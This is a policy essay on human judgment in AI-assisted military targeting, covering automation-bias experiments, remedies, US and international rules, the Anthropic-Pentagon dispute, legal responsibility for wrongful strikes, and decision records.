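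People sometimes ignore LLM advice that they should take. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with an LLM scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74, but the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Today's models are far stronger, so the exact scores are a poor guide to their performance, but the trial still shows that a good adviser does not automatically produce good joint decisions.

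The effects of undue distrust depend on the advice. An officer who unfairly rejects a target nomination spares a lawful target, perhaps losing a military advantage, but patients may die if the officer unfairly dismisses an alert about a hospital. The aversion in the Israeli experiments was to proposals to strike, so it does not show that officers would take a machine's warnings seriously.

### Which remedies work

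Armed forces could try five main remedies. Researchers have tested the first, *explanations*, in several settings, with mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, made officers' evaluations more thoughtful. In medicine, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that may explain the difference: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A user can easily check a box around a launcher in an image, but not a statement that a man's movements over six months match those of known militants.

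Reducing officers' distrust of AI advice is an improvement only if the advice deserves trust. Suppose 20 of 100 AI target nominations are wrong, and officers approve 60 of the 100 without explanations and 75 with them. If officers approve right and wrong nominations at the same rate in both cases, the explanations raise the number of wrong approvals from 12 to 15.

LLMs may make this worse because they write so well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that generative models increase automation bias, but that the studies it examined did not test this directly. It would be unwise to assume that well-written justifications are harmless, or to put a figure on the harm.

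The second remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered before the AI did. But an officer approving a nomination sees the software's answer first, so the 8.3 per cent figure for cadets probably understates the deference to expect in a headquarters.

Forming a judgment before seeing the software's output is harder in targeting, where the officer would often never have looked at a building if the software hadn't nominated it. An analyst could still use the raw records to answer narrower questions before seeing the software's label, such as what the building is and when anyone last saw it. That takes a second person's time, so a force might do it only when the records are old or civilians are nearby.

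Independent judgment fails if the person and the software share a mistaken assumption. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in how people walk and behave. The software may flag a disabled civilian whose gait is missing from the training data, and a reviewer who also finds the gait suspicious will see nothing to correct. Greipl doubts that setting time requirements or forcing reviewers to engage with the output will be enough. In this example, knowing about the gap in the training data would help the reviewer more than looking at the video for longer.

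*Displayed provenance*, the third remedy, has less experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* tests it, along with independent verification and committing to an answer first, on an LLM that reviews another program's findings. The test is relevant to any force planning to have one AI check another, since the checker may defer too, but it does not show how officers would behave. The annotation experiment suggests that provenance will work better if the original is one click away and rejecting a claim takes no more effort than accepting it. Provenance lets someone catch an error but cannot make them act on it. Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed explicit warnings that their intelligence was out of date.

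Software can also display the case against its own recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) built a system that selected which LLM-written arguments to show people: arguments for the AI's prediction to increase reliance on it, and arguments against it to reduce reliance. The task was guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For the same prediction, the system could mention that the person worked in the private sector or that the person had little schooling. Whoever controls that selection can steer the decision. Targeting software also cannot identify in advance which of its nominations deserve doubt, or it would not have made them. A fixed rule is safer, such as always showing the strongest evidence that a building is civilian.

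*Training* is the most popular remedy and the hardest to judge. Horowitz says that the West Point results suggest it could be effective, but every group of cadets received it, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of selection, skill or the passage of three years. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges about their attitudes to AI, but did not measure what they did with its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from LLM support when they also receive training in AI. The radiology results suggest that training has limits, since even the most experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy.

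The content of the training probably matters more than its length. If reliance does peak among people who know a little about AI, a short course on what it can do might increase deference. Practice on realistic files with known errors seems more promising, because it lets officers see how the software fails. A force could test this by randomly assigning officers to this practice or their usual training, then giving both groups files with errors such as a school recorded as a barracks or a summary that omits a lease. Including omissions matters because the West Point design could not detect errors of that kind. The testers would need to count the sound nominations that officers reject as well as the errors they catch, since officers who learned only to reject nominations would also score well on the errors.

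## Rules for keeping human judgment in AI-assisted targeting

A force can stop training its officers to question software when it gets busy, unless a rule requires the training. Article 57 binds the force either way, but it does not mention training courses, test reports or software logs. More detailed rules cover these subjects, and officials wrote most of them with weapons in mind.

### Which rules apply now

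The main American policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites a congressional analyst who explains that this does not mean manual control, since a person may study the surroundings and then deploy a weapon that operates by itself.

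Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and give its reasons.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

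The directive applies to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets an operator has selected. Software that writes a paragraph for a planner is hard to classify as a weapon system.

A similar problem affects legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The better reading seems to be that Article 36 covers software that selects or ranks targets, because a force that finds its targets in a new way has changed its method of attack, and reviews are meant to find legal problems before people are killed. The opposing argument is that an LLM that drafts target nominations is no more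 a means of warfare than a map is, since neither hurts anyone.

A review would still miss a good deal. Lawyers usually review a system before a force adopts it, but a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. Lawyers who examine only the software also can't tell whether officers will defer to it.

One American law already covers advisory software more directly. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing its AI models, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but a summariser that one headquarters built for 40 planners might not. Congress set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, and the assessments are not due until almost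 two years after the first strikes on Iran.

Civilian-harm policy had a wider reach because it covered harm from military operations in general, not just from one class of weapon. Just Security explains that the policy's procedures helped commanders understand where civilians were, reduce the risk to them, investigate when things went wrong and learn from the results. It proposes judging targeting software by the same aims, for instance whether the software recognises civilian buildings and flags signs of civilian life. The Pentagon has since eliminated the posts held by the people most likely to insist on such a test. A faster campaign also gives the remaining investigators more cases.

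International talks have produced principles but no binding rule on AI targeting support. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Advisory software is largely outside the scope of those talks. The UN General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in December 2024, with a resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the technology's life cycle.

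A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023. Sixty-one states endorsed its non-binding "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration; neither the United States nor China did. These texts may influence what armed forces regard as normal, but a commander would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

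### The gap for software that advises

Suppose a force fires a guided missile at Site 417, the invented compound with the possible farming lease. Lawyers have reviewed the missile, testers have measured how close it lands to its aim point, and it works perfectly. The mistake is in the line "Missile repair depot, active", which an LLM wrote. No rule written for weapons clearly required anyone to test that LLM.

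Article 57 still governs the attack, so the gap does not make a careless strike lawful. The rules lack duties that apply before an attack, while the software is still easy to fix. If the same software launched missiles by itself, it would form part of an autonomous weapon and need approval from senior officials. The gap also creates a bad incentive, because a force can avoid that process by adding an approval button, even if the officer presses it every time.

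In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said planners used to propose a way to destroy a particular target. Now, he said, they ask software what to attack and with what, and then have it build the plan. In the older process, planners with different expertise checked one another's work. Software may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the software reached its decision.

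It is hard to decide which tools a rule closing the gap should cover. An AI weather forecast also affects when aircraft bomb a bridge. If every such tool needed approval from three senior officials, some headquarters would do without software that could have warned them about a clinic. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that targeting software "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. As a partial answer, Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

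It would also help to base scrutiny on what the software does. A tool that only retrieves documents needs some testing for omissions, but one that ranks targets, drafts nominations or estimates civilian deaths needs much more scrutiny, because its output can replace a judgment that Article 57 requires.

### Two provisions in the 2027 defence bill

The House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027 both address military AI. House section 1524 would extend the Pentagon's policy beyond weapons to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. It expressly includes target development, weaponeering and operational planning, and plainly covers Maven. The Pentagon would have a year to revise its policy, which must preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises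 and terminates the use of force.

Senate section 1647 is more detailed. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems must be "designed and employed in a manner that enables" people to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its target selection. The text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a Democratic bill that would make it policy to "maximize uses" of AI while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Those aims conflict when oversight takes longer than the campaign plan allows, as it would at 1,000 targets an hour.

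The central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is weaker than it sounds. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from which the committee took substantial portions, defines it as a human's *ability* with respect to a weapon system. An officer can have the ability to question target nominations and still approve 300 without questioning any. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* makes the related criticism that the Senate text does not detail what human judgment would look like.

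The House provision therefore fits advisory software better, while the Senate provision gives the Pentagon less freedom to decide what the safeguards should be. A good law would apply the Senate's requirements to everything the House's definition covers, after rewriting those that make sense only for a weapon. For example, a requirement for manual control means little for software that produces a summary.

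Neither provision is law. The full House passed its bill, while the Senate's version came from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December 2026 and is still a bill. Its titles on procurement and research include a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, but no section on human judgment in targeting. Whether a later title keeps section 1647 or section 1524, and in what form, is unconfirmed. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final wording might differ substantially from the committees' drafts.

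### What the proposals would require

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and Just Security compares them in detail. The table lists their most specific requirements alongside those of the two NDAA provisions.

| What a reviewer needs | Most specific proposals |
|---|---|
| Time and information | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs (Secure and Accountable Military AI Act); adequate monitoring data (section 1647) |
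| Training to question outputs | Operators assess outputs for compliance with the law (HALO Act); training in human-machine teaming (Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act); study of AI's effects on people's skills (WARP Act) |
| Testing with people in place | Tests with a realistic civilian presence and of how people and machines interact (HALO Act); error rates no higher than those of trained operators (AI Guardrails Act) |
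| Records | Target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses (section 1647); separate records of human and machine actions (HALO Act) |
| Power to stop | Means to intervene or terminate (section 1647); operators able to disable a system (HALO Act); procedures to identify who terminates force (section 1524) |

The bills are weakest on review time. None of them sets a limit on how many files one person may handle, but Congress could require each headquarters to time its reviewers and accept no more targets than they can check. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock and 35 minutes per target, as in the earlier example, the limit would be about 820 targets a day. If the commander wanted 1,000, the headquarters would have to find more reviewers or show why some targets needed less work.

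The rule on uncertain outputs would miss Site 417 because the site's summary no longer included the word "probable". An old observation date or civilians living nearby would be a more reliable trigger for extra review.

Of the bills, only the HALO Act would have operators assess outputs for compliance with international law. The others concentrate on technical competence. Just Security notes that none of the bills describes how training should address automation bias, and the experiments on reviewers give legislators little basis for prescribing a particular course. A sensible law would require forces to measure whether their training works.

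The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". That list of uses seems to describe Maven, but the act would cover a planning platform in a headquarters only if the Pentagon counted the platform as part of a weapon.

The AI Guardrails Act sets an unusually clear standard by comparing a tool with trained operators, but a tool could meet it and still lead to more wrongful strikes. Suppose human analysts get 10 of every 100 nominations wrong, and the reviewing officer catches half of those errors, so 5 get through. New software gets only 8 wrong, but because its files are fluent and usually right, the officer catches only a quarter of the errors, and 6 get through. Testers should therefore compare how many errors remain after review, with and without the software.

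Such a test needs a fair number of files with known errors. If testers plant 20 errors and the reviewers catch every one, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 14 per cent. With 100 planted errors and no misses, that upper limit falls to about 3 per cent. Under the Senate text, the Pentagon's operational test office would do the testing. This year's budget request proposes cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

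For AI targeting support, the power to stop must also cover the attack as well as the software. An operator who disables a targeting platform can prevent it from producing more nominations, but can't stop a missile already in flight that way. An analyst who finds the lease at Site 417 must be able to put a hold on the strike. Otherwise, a headquarters could comply with the rule by letting its staff turn off the software, without giving them any power to halt an attack.

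### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also try to limit what a force does with its software. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. In early 2026, after the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

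The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about authority. Elected officials and military commanders answer for how a country fights, and a company that can withdraw a model during a campaign could endanger the people relying on it. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer knows things about a model's failures that its customers don't.

The courts have since split. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but not to punish the company through wider measures. In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's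 supply chain risk label in a separate, narrower case, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options.

The government has meanwhile made it harder for any supplier to impose such limits. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to restrict government use of their products, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum also bars vendors from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model.

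Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Site 417 could still have reached the approval screen. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows an LLM to select the reports, omit the lease and draft the nomination, as long as an officer approves the result. The officer could approve it in 18 seconds without breaching the contract. Anthropic would probably not know, because it cannot monitor each use on a classified network. A family living beside the target could not enforce the contract, because they are not a party to it.

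Contracts could help more if armed forces used them to obtain information. A force could require its supplier to hand over test results, give notice before changing a model, link claims to their sources and preserve outputs for investigators. These terms would not give the company a say over military operations. But the force has to want them, so a contract can help carry out a policy of careful review but is a poor substitute for one.

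### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

Existing forms of responsibility still apply when a force uses AI, as Just Security observes, but they can be harder to apply when a strike has several causes. An old record, a bad summary and a tired officer might together lead to a strike that none of them would have caused alone.

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, including acts that exceed their orders. A failure to take feasible precautions is a breach whether or not anyone meant to harm civilians. The state cannot pass this responsibility to a software company, because its own forces chose to act on the software's output. It owes reparation for a breach, though victims often have no court that can order it to pay.

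A commander may be responsible for subordinates' conduct as well as for personal decisions. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' violations and failed to prevent or punish them. The standard for "should have known" varies by treaty. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, the test is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the test is whether they should have known in the circumstances, which leaves less room for a commander who avoided finding out. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Rome Statute.

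Software is not a subordinate, so the doctrine of command responsibility does not make a commander liable for the software's mistakes. The Rome Statute also requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may be no crime if an analyst honestly relied on a wrong summary. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I fits carelessness at a headquarters better because it refers to breaches, which need not be crimes, and to disciplinary as well as penal responsibility.

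War crimes require more than carelessness. The Rome Statute covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The judges in the Galić case accepted a somewhat lower standard for attacks on civilians, holding that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence.

Suppose three commanders each approve a strike on a building that is really a school in normal use. The first has a recent, carefully checked file with no sign of this, and has probably breached no duty. The second sees a warning that the record is ten years old and approves the strike without asking for a check, which is very likely a breach of the duty to verify. Under the Galić standard, a prosecutor could argue that the second commander was reckless, but would need to prove that the commander was aware of a serious risk that the building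 was civilian. The record's age may not be enough to prove that. The third knows that children are inside and that the building has no military use, so ordering the attack is a war crime under either standard.

If software leaves a warning about a school out of its summary, a commander may approve the attack without ever seeing the warning. The school is in as much danger as if the commander had ignored the warning, but there is no evidence that the commander knowingly disregarded the risk. If somebody deliberately configured the screen to hide such warnings, that decision deserves as much attention from investigators as the approval of the attack.

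Discipline is more likely than prosecution after a mistaken strike. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the American military took administrative action against 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital. Such discipline can cover negligence, including that of people who set an impossible pace. The HALO Act would help identify them by requiring rules on a clear chain of command for each covered system within 90 days of becoming law. The rules should name whoever decides how many targets the staff must process, as well as whoever approves each target.

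### Records for reconstructing a decision

An investigator cannot tell these commanders apart without knowing what each of them saw. The final nomination is not enough, because it contains the result of the earlier choices and not the alternatives. For Site 417, an adequate record would include:

- **The source material.** The database entry as it read that day, all eleven attached reports, the satellite image and the date of each observation. A later correction must not overwrite the old entry.
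- **The software.** The version of every model, its instructions and settings, and any threshold in use, with the name of whoever last changed it.
- **The path through the system.** The planner's exact question, the documents the search returned and passed over, the "heavy truck" label with its score, and every draft of the summary and ranking.
- **The screen.** What the commander saw at the moment of approval, including alerts, and what was one click away.
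- **The human decisions.** Who checked which fact, what they changed, what doubts they raised, and the commander's reasons for judging the target lawful and the expected harm acceptable.
- **Everything after approval.** New information, changes to the weapon or the hour, orders to hold, and what the strike actually hit.

Section 1647's requirement to record the "logic" of target selection is hard to meet with LLMs, because the reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its output. Asking the same question again later may give a different answer, and the vendor may have retired the model by the time of an investigation. The force should therefore save the inputs and outputs when the model is used. If the model is still available, investigators can add the report on the lease to the saved inputs, run the model again, and see whether Site 417 drops in the ranking.

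A force could store the records without serious difficulty. If each file took up 50 megabytes, the records for all 13,000 targets that American forces hit in Iran in the first 38 days would come to 650 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. At a gigabyte per file, they would take 13 terabytes. Live video would take far more space, but a force could keep only the footage from around each strike. Writing down reasons would be a greater burden because it takes staff time. At three minutes per target and 1,000 targets a day, it would take 3,000 minutes a day, which would require about two more people on duty around the clock.

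A log showing that an officer had a report open for four minutes does not prove that the officer read it, and officers who know that investigators count clicks may open every report without reading it. Detailed logs could also make people reluctant to write down doubts that might later count against them. Protecting staff from discipline for good-faith objections would help, as would crediting them for catching mistaken nominations.

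The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses could serve this purpose if it included errors that a reviewer stopped before launch. A nomination that an officer rejected because the supposed depot was a school is a near miss that other headquarters need to hear about. The force should also keep records of sound nominations and wrongful rejections, so that investigators can work out how often reviewers were right.

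Someone with no stake in the outcome must be able to read the records. The full records may contain sources that a state has good reason to protect, so a cleared inspector or a congressional committee could examine them and publish the findings without revealing those sources.
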